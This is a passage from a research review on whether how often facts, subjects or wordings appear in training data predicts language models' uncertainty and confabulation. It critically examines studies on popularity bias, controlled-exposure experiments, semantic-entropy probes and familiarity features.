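Qwen2's answers to the basketball questions suggest that rarity does not reliably produce uncertainty. The model got only 10% of them right, but its average confidence was 0.75, not far below its 0.82 on films. Even if it was completely confident in every right answer, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.72. Long names can inflate this measure, but most big cities have short names, so inflation is unlikely to explain such a high figure. In one similar case, Llama 3 was asked who directed *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté* and named Coline Serreau with a confidence of 0.95. The director was Claude Lelouch. The film appears in 16 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with an average of 26 for the films in the study.

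When the models were wrong, their answers tended to be more popular than the right answers and to co-occur less often with the subject. Ni and colleagues interpret this as overgeneralisation, in which a model that has learned a frequent answer uses it in many similar contexts. This fits the account in which models fall back on frequent answers. It could also explain the high confidence on basketball, since a well-known city is a good guess for anyone's birthplace and a model may give it every time. But a wrong answer picked at random from text would also tend to be popular, because popular names appear more often. Without a comparison with that baseline, the pattern isn't strong evidence.

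Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to study how popular answers attract language models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They took questions from four existing sets, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question, and scored every answer's popularity from 0 to 1 using Wikipedia page views. They then created up to six versions of each question. Five versions kept the same right answer and varied only the popularity of the three wrong options, which were all more popular than the right answer in the "popular trap" version and all less popular in the reverse version. The sixth version made "None of the above" the right answer.

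Across 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average probability that models assigned to their chosen option stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether that option was obscure, middling or very popular. Accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure choices to 0.03 for very popular ones.

The study's design could produce most of the sharp fall in accuracy. In several versions, the researchers deliberately chose wrong options that were more popular than the right one, so a popular choice is very likely to be wrong. In the largest question set, only 6.8% of right answers have a popularity above 0.7. Suppose half of the wrong options are also above 0.7, and a model with no preference for popular answers picks among the four options at random. Only about 4% of its choices with a popularity above 0.7 would be right, which is close to the 3% that Abdallah and colleagues found.

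Abdallah and colleagues' correlation of −0.89 between the popularity of the chosen option and whether it is right has the same weakness. It comes from the popular-trap version, where every wrong option is more popular than the right answer to the same question, so even a model that picks at random would tend to show a negative correlation. A better test is whether accuracy falls when the wrong options become more popular. On questions from MuSiQue, a set that requires combining several facts, accuracy barely changed for Llama 3 8B (44.9% to 45.5%) or Qwen2.5 7B (41.0% to 42.0%), and it rose for Gemma 2 9B (29.3% to 33.6%). Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous but irrelevant options may be easier to rule out. Accuracy did fall for some more capable models, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These drops are evidence that those models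 favor popular answers, but the effect is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

Abdallah and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked the knowledge. Five models answered the MuSiQue questions without any options, and each was then given the popular-trap version of the questions it had got right. They chose correctly only 52% of the time, so they often failed even when they knew the answer. Some of these failures may come from the multiple-choice format, since four of the five models got fewer than half of all the questions right even with randomly chosen wrong options. In a further check, about 29% of the errors in the popular-trap version were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse version. This result is less persuasive, because random guessing would produce 25%.

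The steady confidence matters more for the hypothesis than the falling accuracy. Models were about as sure of a very popular choice as of an obscure one, although the popular choices were nearly always wrong. But a probability of 0.55 among four options doesn't indicate especially high confidence. If the other three options share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.18 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.39. The study also varies the popularity of the options while the question stays the same, so it provides little evidence about whether a rarer question makes a model less certain.

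### Popular misconceptions

Semantic entropy mostly fails to flag the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The AUROC of 0.58 mentioned earlier is for Qwen2-7B, and *The Confidence Manifold* reports similarly poor scores of 0.55 to 0.60 across four models.

Besides semantic entropy, another measure that fails on misconceptions is the probability a model assigns to an answer being true when shown that answer. With Qwen2-7B, this probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets covering science, common sense and fact-checking, but at most 0.64 on TruthfulQA. The model's trouble with misconceptions evidently doesn't come from a general inability to judge answers.

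Consistent answers about popular topics fit the hypothesis, but the comparison includes no counts of how often the training data states each misconception or its correction. The idea that repetition makes the models certain therefore remains an inference from how TruthfulQA chose its questions. A direct test would count both statements and check whether entropy is lowest when one greatly outnumbers the other.

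### How easily a prompt changes the answer

Du and colleagues approached the question from another angle, and they could count facts in the model's real training data. They reasoned that a model with firm knowledge of a subject should be hard to talk out of its answer. So they placed statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured how much the distribution over answers moved. Their *susceptibility* score is the mutual information between the added statement and the answer:

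$$\chi = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the answers pooled over all the added statements, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the entropy of the answers under each statement, averaged over the statements. If half the statements name Paris and half name Rome, and the model always answers with the city named in the statement, then $H(A)$ is ln 2, $H(A \mid C)$ is zero, and the score is 0.69 nats. If the model's answers don't depend on the statement, the score is zero.

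The experiment covered 122 kinds of fact, such as official languages and capitals, each with 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones and 600 added statements. For Pythia 6.9B, a model trained on the Pile, the score had a rank correlation of −0.23 with how often the subject and the right answer appear within 50 words of each other in that data. Facts that appeared more often in the data were somewhat harder to override. Answers about real subjects were also significantly harder to sway than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real subjects.

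The correlation of −0.23 is weak, but the highest susceptibility scores fell steadily as the co-occurrence count rose, while rare facts had both high and low scores. A model's answer therefore seems to be very easy to change only when the fact is rarely stated. If uncertainty follows the same pattern, a correlation coefficient will understate how well frequency predicts certainty for common facts and overstate how well it predicts uncertainty for rare ones.

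Susceptibility is only loosely related to answer uncertainty, though. A model that splits its answers evenly between Paris and Rome whatever it reads has zero susceptibility, and so does one that always answers Paris. A model might also be sure of its answer when asked plainly but still defer to whatever the prompt asserts. Du and colleagues also used the distribution over the next token rather than over whole answers, which can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token. Their result fits the often-stated-fact version of the hypothesis but can't confirm it.

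### Counts in place of the model's own confidence

If frequency predicts uncertainty well enough, software could check the training data instead of the model to decide when an answer is doubtful. This could be useful in retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. Fetching takes time and is unnecessary when the model can already answer correctly. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) proposes using the pretraining data to quantify uncertainty and decide when to fetch. The idea is appealing for subjects on which a model is confidently wrong, because a low count doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

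The revised study by Ni and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of signal. They used each signal to sort answers into right and wrong and reported the percentage sorted correctly. For a single signal, they chose the cutoff that worked best on one half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Averaged over six models, the results were:

| Signal | Films | Songs | Basketball |
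|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's popularity | 70.3 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Co-occurrence of the subject and the model's answer | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 |
| Token probability | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 |
| Agreement between repeated samples | 79.3 | 83.5 | 67.2 |
| Token probability with all the popularity measures | 91.5 | 87.9 | 71.9 |

Co-occurrence performed better than both of the model's own signals on films and songs, but worse than both on basketball. The comparison with repeated samples is the most relevant to confabulation, because agreement between samples is close to what semantic entropy measures. For most models, Ni and colleagues drew ten extra answers and had another model judge whether they meant the same thing.

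Counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both a film and the director named by the model is a crude way of looking up the answer. If the model invents a director, the count will usually be at or near zero, and if it names the real one, the film's own article will usually mention both. This is a simpler explanation for co-occurrence's success than a link between frequency and uncertainty. The signal would work even for a model whose confidence had no connection with frequency. The explanation also accounts for the method's poor results on birthplaces, since articles mention players alongside many cities. The method correctly classified 65.2% of GPT-3.5's answers about basketball players, about the same as labelling every answer wrong.

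The subject's popularity is a fairer test of the hypothesis because it doesn't depend on the answer. It was clearly worse than token probability at spotting errors on all three sets, and on basketball it was barely better than chance for most models. The evidence that counts can beat a model's confidence at this task therefore comes from counts that include the answer. A count based on the question alone seems to be a poor substitute for asking the model several times.

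Counts contain information that confidence lacks. Ni and colleagues divided their open models' answers into four groups by confidence and compared right with wrong answers inside each group. For films, right answers co-occurred with the subject in about 10 more articles than wrong ones in the least confident group, and in 16 more in the most confident group. These differences should have been close to zero if token probability already reflected everything that frequency could reveal about an answer. That is why combining the signals worked best on all three sets. Asking a model to rate its familiarity with the subject, the answer and the link between them from 1 to 10 helped less, and adding those ratings to token probability raised the score by only about two or three percentage points.

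## Experiments that change the exposure or the wording

Experiments can separate the three kinds of commonness, which correlational studies can't fully do. If researchers control how many times a model is trained on a fact and keep the subject and the question the same, any difference in the answers must come from the fact's frequency. They can also keep the fact the same and change the wording. Most of these experiments measure whether an answer is right or which of two answers a model prefers, and few measure how much the answers vary.

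In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* removed the documents relevant to certain questions from the training data, trained a new model on the rest, and checked whether it still answered those questions correctly. The results support a causal effect of exposure on accuracy, but the experiment did not measure uncertainty. Removing every document that mentions a subject and an answer together also removes text about the subject, so the experiment changes both how often the two appear together and how often the subject appears at all.

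### A controlled dose of one association

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied how often a fact appeared in training while keeping the frequency of its subject fixed. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. In each pair, one person is the right answer to a later question and the other is the wrong one. At the lowest dose, 2 sentences link the wrong person to institution B and 2 link the right person to institution F. At the highest dose, each of these links appears in 28 sentences, and the extra sentences replace ones that state a neutral fact. The right person's link to B and the wrong person's link to F each appear in 2 sentences at every dose.

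For each of five doses, the researchers reloaded the original model and trained its last four blocks of layers on the 4,000 sentences, going through them twice. They did this with three models of about 3 billion parameters and three random seeds.

The test prompt contains short biographies of both people and asks which one fits a description. Both biographies mention the same institution, either B or F, so it can't help to identify the right person. Other facts in the prompt settle the question. The researchers measured how far the shared institution nonetheless swayed the model:

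$$m(x) = \ell(y_w \mid x) - \ell(y_r \mid x) \qquad\qquad u_\Delta = m(x_B) - m(x_F)$$

Here $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token of a person's name, $y_w$ is the wrong person and $y_r$ is the right one. If the model ignores the institution, $u_\Delta$ is zero. If $u_\Delta$ is positive, mentioning B moves the model towards the person linked with B in training.

| Model | $u_\Delta$ at 2 sentences | At 15 sentences | At 28 sentences | Rank correlation with dose, by seed |
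|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 |

These correlations aren't comparable to the much weaker ones in the studies of trivia questions, because each uses only five points, and each point is an average over 50 pairs, which removes most of the variation between questions. Five values have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into perfect order at random. It is better evidence that the effect grew with the dose in all nine combinations of model and seed.

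The size of the effect varies a lot between models. When every name has four tokens, switching the shared institution from F to B at the highest dose multiplies the odds of the wrong person by about 9.5 for Ministral, 2.5 for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

Tong and colleagues caution that they trained existing models further and did not reconstruct the original pretraining data. They claim only that the relative frequency of an association can change which candidate a model later prefers. How much this happens in ordinary pretraining is still an open question.

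The experiment also didn't measure answer entropy, which a change in preference can raise or lower. If a model initially favours the right person, strengthening the link to the wrong one should raise the entropy until the two are about equally likely, and then lower it. The experiment can't test the missing-facts account, because the prompt supplies every fact the model needs.

### Learning invented people from scratch

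In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) controlled everything their models read by training them only on generated biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthdate, a university and an employer. The models were small, and the standard one had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The researchers wrote the biographies from interchangeable sentence templates and reserved some templates for testing each person, so a model had to complete sentences it hadn't seen about that person and couldn't rely on memorized ones.

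Their main measure is the loss on the attribute, the negative log-probability of the correct value. They compare it with the lowest loss a model could reach using only how common each value is, with no information about individuals. For an attribute that is a day of the year, with all 365 equally likely, this baseline would be 5.90 nats.

The models first learned the overall frequencies and reached the baseline, then stayed there for a long time before starting to learn about individuals. During this plateau, the loss indicates the models' uncertainty as well as their error. A model that has learned nothing about individuals can match the baseline only if its probabilities match the population frequencies, since any other distribution would give a higher loss. So at this stage the models were about as uncertain about a person who had appeared several times in training as about one who had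 never appeared.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears in a given amount of training. Models therefore seem to need roughly the same number of biographies per person, however many people there are, before they start learning individual facts, while an ideal learner would need only one.

What a model learns about a person depends on more than that person's own count. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to a general skill that models develop during the plateau, which is to look back at the name when predicting an attribute. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one (the weights that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on), the plateau disappeared. If a model can learn this skill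 from common people and use it on rare ones, a few mentions of an obscure person might teach it nothing early in training but quite a lot later. Later training on new people, however, quickly damaged what the models had stored about the old ones.

The finding most directly relevant to the hypothesis is that as soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. A calibrated model would predict the population frequencies for these people. If a model instead gives 90% of its probability to one arbitrary birthday, its entropy falls from 5.90 to 0.91 nats, while its average loss on unseen people rises to about 8.2 nats.

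This counts against the idea that a missing fact always produces a wide spread of answers. Models could still be less certain about people absent from their training data than about people in it, because "overconfident" only means more confident than the evidence warrants. These are also very small models trained on very uniform text.

### Changing the share of singletons

The singleton bound depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns varied that number. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and copied each record a random number of times. By changing the distribution of the number of copies, they could make singletons rare, universal or anything in between. They then drew 10,000 records and trained a bigram model,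 which chooses each item based only on the one before it.

As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. The direction fits the theory, in which the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus the miscalibration, ignoring small correction terms. Under this bound, an error rate of only 50% at a singleton rate of 100% implies a miscalibration of at least 0.5. However, bigram models can make errors by joining the start of one film's record to the end of another's, which a language model that uses the whole context need not do.

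Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers, the networks behind current language models, on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in 6 of 8 configurations and no loss of accuracy. We can't learn much about rare questions from this result, though it looks like strong evidence that exposure matters. Repetition makes a model give more probability to the repeated facts, so when it generates text freely, it can make fewer false statements by stating those facts more often, even if its answer to a question about a rare fact doesn't change.

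Both parts of the study measured errors, and the researchers also calculated miscalibration over all of a model's output. Neither measures the uncertainty of a model's answers to a given question.

### Removing words from the prompt

One experiment on wording did measure answer entropy. In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) took 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and progressively removed whole sentences, specific details that a language model had picked out, or random tokens, which they replaced with spaces. They sampled 100 answers to each version. Accuracy fell for every model as the prompt lost text, and the entropy of the chosen options rose. In the larger models, entropy rose at every step.

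Removing text from a prompt can make it strange, but it also removes information, so if the model becomes less certain, the strangeness may not be the cause. If a case description mentions fever, a rash and a recent trip abroad, and we delete the trip, more diseases fit the description, so even a perfect doctor would be less sure of the diagnosis.

Removing random tokens from a question makes the text unusual and also destroys information, so either could cause the rise in entropy. Removing whole sentences partly separates these two effects, because what remains is ordinary English. The remaining text is also shorter, so its total log-probability will usually be higher. If we measure commonness by total log-probability, these questions generally became more common while the answers became more uncertain, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

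Zhang and colleagues attribute their results entirely to the information in the prompt. They prove that, for an idealised model that interprets prompts perfectly, entropy falls as a prompt gains relevant information. They also found that adding irrelevant material can raise entropy. Lost information can't explain this increase, but distraction might.

Tong and colleagues used a control that comes closer to isolating the effect of strangeness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the questions about pairs of scientists and neutralised short phrases by replacing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, with an average embedding. This turned part of the prompt into an input that never occurs in normal text. When the phrase named a relevant attribute, such as an award, the model's preference between the two scientists shifted by an average of 0.45 nats per token for questions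 it had answered wrongly and 0.50 for those it had answered correctly. When they neutralised an unrelated phrase of the same length, the shifts were 0.04 and 0.00.

So strange input by itself didn't push the model consistently towards either scientist. It may still have had an effect, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. A smaller test with sampled answers suggests that it did. On 91 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, it named the right scientist in 37.9% of samples:

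| Phrase neutralised | Samples naming the right scientist |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% |
| The one favouring the right scientist | 15.4% |
| One unrelated phrase (two versions) | 38.0% and 32.5% |
| Two unrelated phrases | 27.7% |

Making two irrelevant phrases unreadable therefore lowered performance by about ten percentage points. But removing a misleading phrase improved performance, although it made the prompt just as strange, so the content of the missing words mattered more than the damage to the text.

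### Rewording the same question

Paraphrasing is a better test of wording because it keeps the question's information the same. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then repeated each question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. They use "confabulation" only for errors that persist through every rewording.

With instructions that ask only for an answer, 62% of the wrongly answered questions received a right answer under at least one of these conditions. The figure was 64% with instructions that also invite the model to say it doesn't know. These figures may overstate the effect of wording, because repeated attempts alone can produce a right answer. If a model had a 10% chance of being right on each independent attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 65% of the time, even if the wording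 had no effect.

The success rate on individual paraphrases is more informative. For a typical question that the models got wrong in its original wording but could sometimes get right, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). If a model knew the fact well and only an unusual phrasing had kept it from recalling it, we would expect most of the paraphrases to succeed. These results fit better with a model that has learned the fact only weakly.

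Kim and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the right answer under each paraphrase with its log-probability under the original question. They did this to check that the paraphrases gave no hints, but the comparison also measures the effect of rewording. The differences centred near zero, so on average rewording had little effect on the log-probability of the right answer.

The answers to these questions did vary. Kim and colleagues computed the entropy of whether the answer was right or wrong across paraphrases, and found about 0.5 to 0.6 bits (0.35 to 0.42 nats) for the recoverable questions. Sorting answers into right and wrong can't increase their entropy, so the entropy of the answers themselves must be at least that high. However, this is variation between wordings, so it isn't the same as semantic entropy.

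Without the invitation to admit ignorance, 36% of the wrongly answered questions got a committed wrong answer every time. With it, 4% did, and another 32% got at least one admission of uncertainty and no right answer. Adding one instruction can therefore change how much uncertainty a model expresses, even when how common the question is stays the same.

None of this directly tests whether more common wordings predict lower uncertainty, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure how common each wording was. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may be just as common as the originals. Their data would suit such a test well, because all 30 versions of a question share the same subject and fact. Someone could check whether the less probable versions get answers with higher semantic entropy.

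### Questions about things that don't exist

No training set can contain the answer to a question about something a model has just invented. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects. One question asks which two particles take part in the fictional "Peterson interaction". The model that wrote it still marked one option as correct. The researchers shuffled the four options and gave all 8,840 questions to every model.

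Random guessing would match the marked option 25% of the time. The models matched it 54% of the time on questions the writer had simply made up, and 86% of the time on questions the writer had based on an invented textbook paragraph, which the answering model never saw. Both figures exclude refusals, which were rare for most models. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, which answered only 44% of the first kind of question but 87% of the second.

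Some of this agreement comes from clues in the options. For most of the models that wrote questions, the marked option was the longest in over half of the paragraph-based questions. When the researchers tried 340 questions themselves, they scored 35% on the first kind and 55% on the second. Both scores are above chance, which suggests people can use the clues too, but well below the models' scores. The researchers also report similar results when models answered freely, without options, so the format can't fully explain the agreement.

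If a lack of exposure always made answers arbitrary, different models should have scattered over the options. They didn't. Applying Fano's inequality to the pooled answers of all 13 models gives an average entropy of at most 0.56 nats for the paragraph-based questions, compared with 1.39 for random choice. (For the other questions the limit is 1.20, which is not much of a constraint.)

However, Zhou and colleagues measured this agreement between models, using only each model's most probable answer. A model that gave one option a probability of 0.28 and the other three 0.24 each would pick the same option every time despite being almost completely uncertain. If all 13 models shared that slight preference, they would agree perfectly. The study therefore shows that answers to unseen questions aren't arbitrary across models, but it doesn't measure how much one model's answers would vary.

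Still, this result is a problem for the common-subject and often-stated-fact versions of the hypothesis, because both counts are zero and the answers were far from random. It fits the common-wording version better. Language models wrote these questions, so the text is presumably quite probable under other language models even though nobody had asked them before. A likely explanation is that the words of a question can suggest an answer. The name of an invented physics effect makes some options sound more natural than others, but a person's name suggests almost nothing about their birthday. That may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

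### How the effects compare in size

Tong and colleagues come closest to putting exposure and wording on one scale, because they measure both as shifts in preference between two names. The exposure figures below are the increases from the lowest dose to the highest.

| Change | Model | Average shift, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 28 sentences instead of 2 | Ministral 3 3B | 0.55 |
| 28 sentences instead of 2 | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.20 |
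| 28 sentences instead of 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 |
| Neutralising a relevant phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Neutralising an unrelated phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Exposure had a larger average effect than strange wording in all three models, though the difference was small for Llama 3.2. Removing relevant content had about as large an effect as adding exposure did in the strongest case. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so their effect sizes can be compared only by rough order of magnitude.

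Learning a birthday from scratch can raise the log-probability of the right answer by up to 5.90 nats, whereas the paraphrases used by Kim and colleagues changed it by about zero on average. The first number is a theoretical maximum, and the second is an average over paraphrases whose effects varied widely, with some turning a wrong answer into a right one. Even so, exposure can matter much more than a typical rewording. Answer entropy can't be compared in this way, because the medical-question experiment changed the information in the prompt and none of the exposure experiments measured the entropy of sampled answers.

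## What models represent internally about familiarity and uncertainty

How common a question is in the training data can affect a model's answer only through what training has changed inside the model. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers use two main tools to search hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the coming answer will be right. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few *features* out of many thousands, each of which often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers have found signals of familiarity or uncertainty with both tools. It matters for the hypothesis whether a familiarity signal reflects the question's wording, the name in it or the fact needed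 to answer it.

### Uncertainty before the first word

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether a probe can predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed the entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained probes to predict the label for four models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. At the end of a short answer, the probes had an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, which means that much of the uncertainty is detectable before the model starts to answer.

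Some of the highest scores may come from probes recognising yes-or-no questions, which are common in BioASQ, one of the four question sets. When a question has only two possible answers, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so recognising the question type can be enough to score well. Kossen and colleagues suspect that this happened with Llama 2 7B.

In a better test of what the probe detects, they gave Llama 2 7B the same TriviaQA questions with a passage from which it could easily work out the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. Adding the passage did not change how often the question, its subject or the fact had appeared in the model's training data, so the signal depends on what the model can use to answer at that moment and is not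 a fixed label for rarity. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the answer in this test, so we don't know whether the signal at the end of the question would respond the same way.

High entropy can also come from a question with many good answers. For example, "Vänern is" has many natural next words, while "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that separates this kind of uncertainty from ignorance. If a small model is unsure of the next token and a much larger one is sure, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, the text is probably open-ended. Probes on the small model predicted which tokens the large model would be sure of, with an AUROC above 0.9. This held even among tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain,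 so the probes weren't relying only on how uncertain it was. The researchers left out borderline tokens, which made the task easier.

A probe may also succeed by picking up clues in the question's text. Kazei checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. The strongest of these used the question's text, its domain and a label for its expected difficulty. At predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer Kazei's own questions correctly, the probe was at most about three percentage points more accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was 25 points on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and 21 on TriviaQA, and most of it remained after Kazei excluded refusals. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, was only about 6 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects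 post-training, since Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

These comparisons concern whether answers are right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues instead predicted entropy, but they had no baseline classifier that saw only the text. So we can't tell how much of their result comes from the model's knowledge and how much from obvious properties of the questions.

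### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that track whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on one group but rarely on the other.

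The best features worked for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The invented titles contain only ordinary words, so the second feature seems to respond to the whole name rather than to rare words. The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

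These features reflect familiarity with the name, not with the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues measured them at the name's last token, and a language model's hidden state at one token can't depend on later tokens. The hidden state at the end of "Steiger" is therefore the same in "Did Rod Steiger win an Oscar?" and "Did Rod Steiger own a sailboat?", so the familiarity signal there is the same, even though a model is much more likely to know about the Oscar.

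The features influence behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly every question about unknown names and also refused one about a famous basketball player. The increase was about twice the size of the hidden state, so it could have had unnatural effects. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is more reassuring evidence of the feature's influence. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

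The researchers also found a plausible mechanism. Certain model components, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was well known, and raising the known-name feature increased it. Familiarity therefore seems to affect both whether the model tries to recall facts and whether it refuses.

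These results don't show that familiarity makes answers vary less. Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals, attention and errors, but not semantic entropy. Strengthening the unknown-name feature could even lower measured entropy, because repeated refusals all count as one answer. Ferrando and colleagues also didn't count how often the names appeared in training, so the connection between these features and frequency is a reasonable inference that they didn't test.

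In another experiment, they looked for features that predict errors at the last token before the answer, when the model has read the whole question. With refusals excluded, the best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This feature comes closer to representing uncertainty about a particular answer, although it too was tested on how well it predicts errors rather than uncertainty.

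### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch off a default tendency to decline to answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. Claude declined at first, but began to invent an answer when they activated signals of familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues got the same result with Gemma and an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown.

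This arrangement could produce confident inventions without any interference from researchers. Suppose someone asks for an obscure fact about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The model recognises the name, which activates the known-name features.
2. Those features suppress the default refusal.
3. The model tries to recall the fact, but training never taught it that fact.
4. It has already begun to answer, so it produces something plausible.

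The account explains why the model answers, but not whether it would give the same answer again. That may depend on whether the model strongly associates the name with a popular wrong answer. Either way, the subject is common and the fact is rare, so a measure of the subject's popularity would predict more certainty than the model's knowledge justifies.

Not every model declines by default. Kazei asked 143 questions about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones and 488 about events presented as later than the training data. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the 488 and none of the others, apparently because the questions mentioned a recent year and not because it detected that it lacked the answer. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly. Whether a model declines or answers by default therefore appears to depend on its post-training, so the pattern in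 Claude or Gemma may not hold for other models.

Qwen's token probabilities were barely lower for obscure questions than for well-known ones. It answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly and 33% of the obscure ones, but its typical token probability fell only from 0.89 to 0.86. The gap between its right and wrong answers was about as small, and their log-probabilities overlapped heavily. Repeated sampling might have revealed larger differences.

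Kazei also identified a direction in Qwen's hidden states that separates refusals from wrong answers. Pushing 30 wrong answers towards refusal made 97% of them open with a typical refusal phrase, but only 30% ended as actual refusals. Pushing 30 refusals the other way turned 77% of them into wrong answers, while 93% of a set of right answers stayed right. The direction controls how the model begins its reply but doesn't add or remove knowledge, so a refusal signal is a poor measure of uncertainty, at least in this model.

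The study's largest model has only 4 billion parameters, and Kazei did not systematically check the reference answers before the experiments. A later automated check of the 400 unverified questions about recent events flagged 22 as having a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. Those mistakes could affect the accuracy figures, but they are unlikely to explain why all the refusals were about recent events.

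### Traces of training frequency

Unlike the studies of names, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the training data. It studies 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays or what a country's capital is, in two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training data is public.

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns its hidden state for the name into a hidden state for "trumpet" through many complicated steps. For some kinds of fact, one simple formula approximates all of them:

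$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the hidden state for the subject and $\mathbf{o}$ is the hidden state that produces the answer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples of each kind of fact. They then used the formula to edit the hidden state for one subject, for instance to make Miles Davis a guitarist, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The success rate measures how well the formula describes the model.

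This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers occurred together in training, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. That favours the version of the hypothesis based on how often a fact is stated. However, each data point is an average over a whole kind of fact, which makes the correlations much higher than they would be for individual questions.

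A model can also know facts for which the formula works badly. In OLMo 7B, the formula became reliable at around 1,000 co-occurrences on average. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times, and the edits worked in 44% of cases, but the model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. So the success rate of the edits reflects heavy exposure to a fact rather than whether the model knows it.

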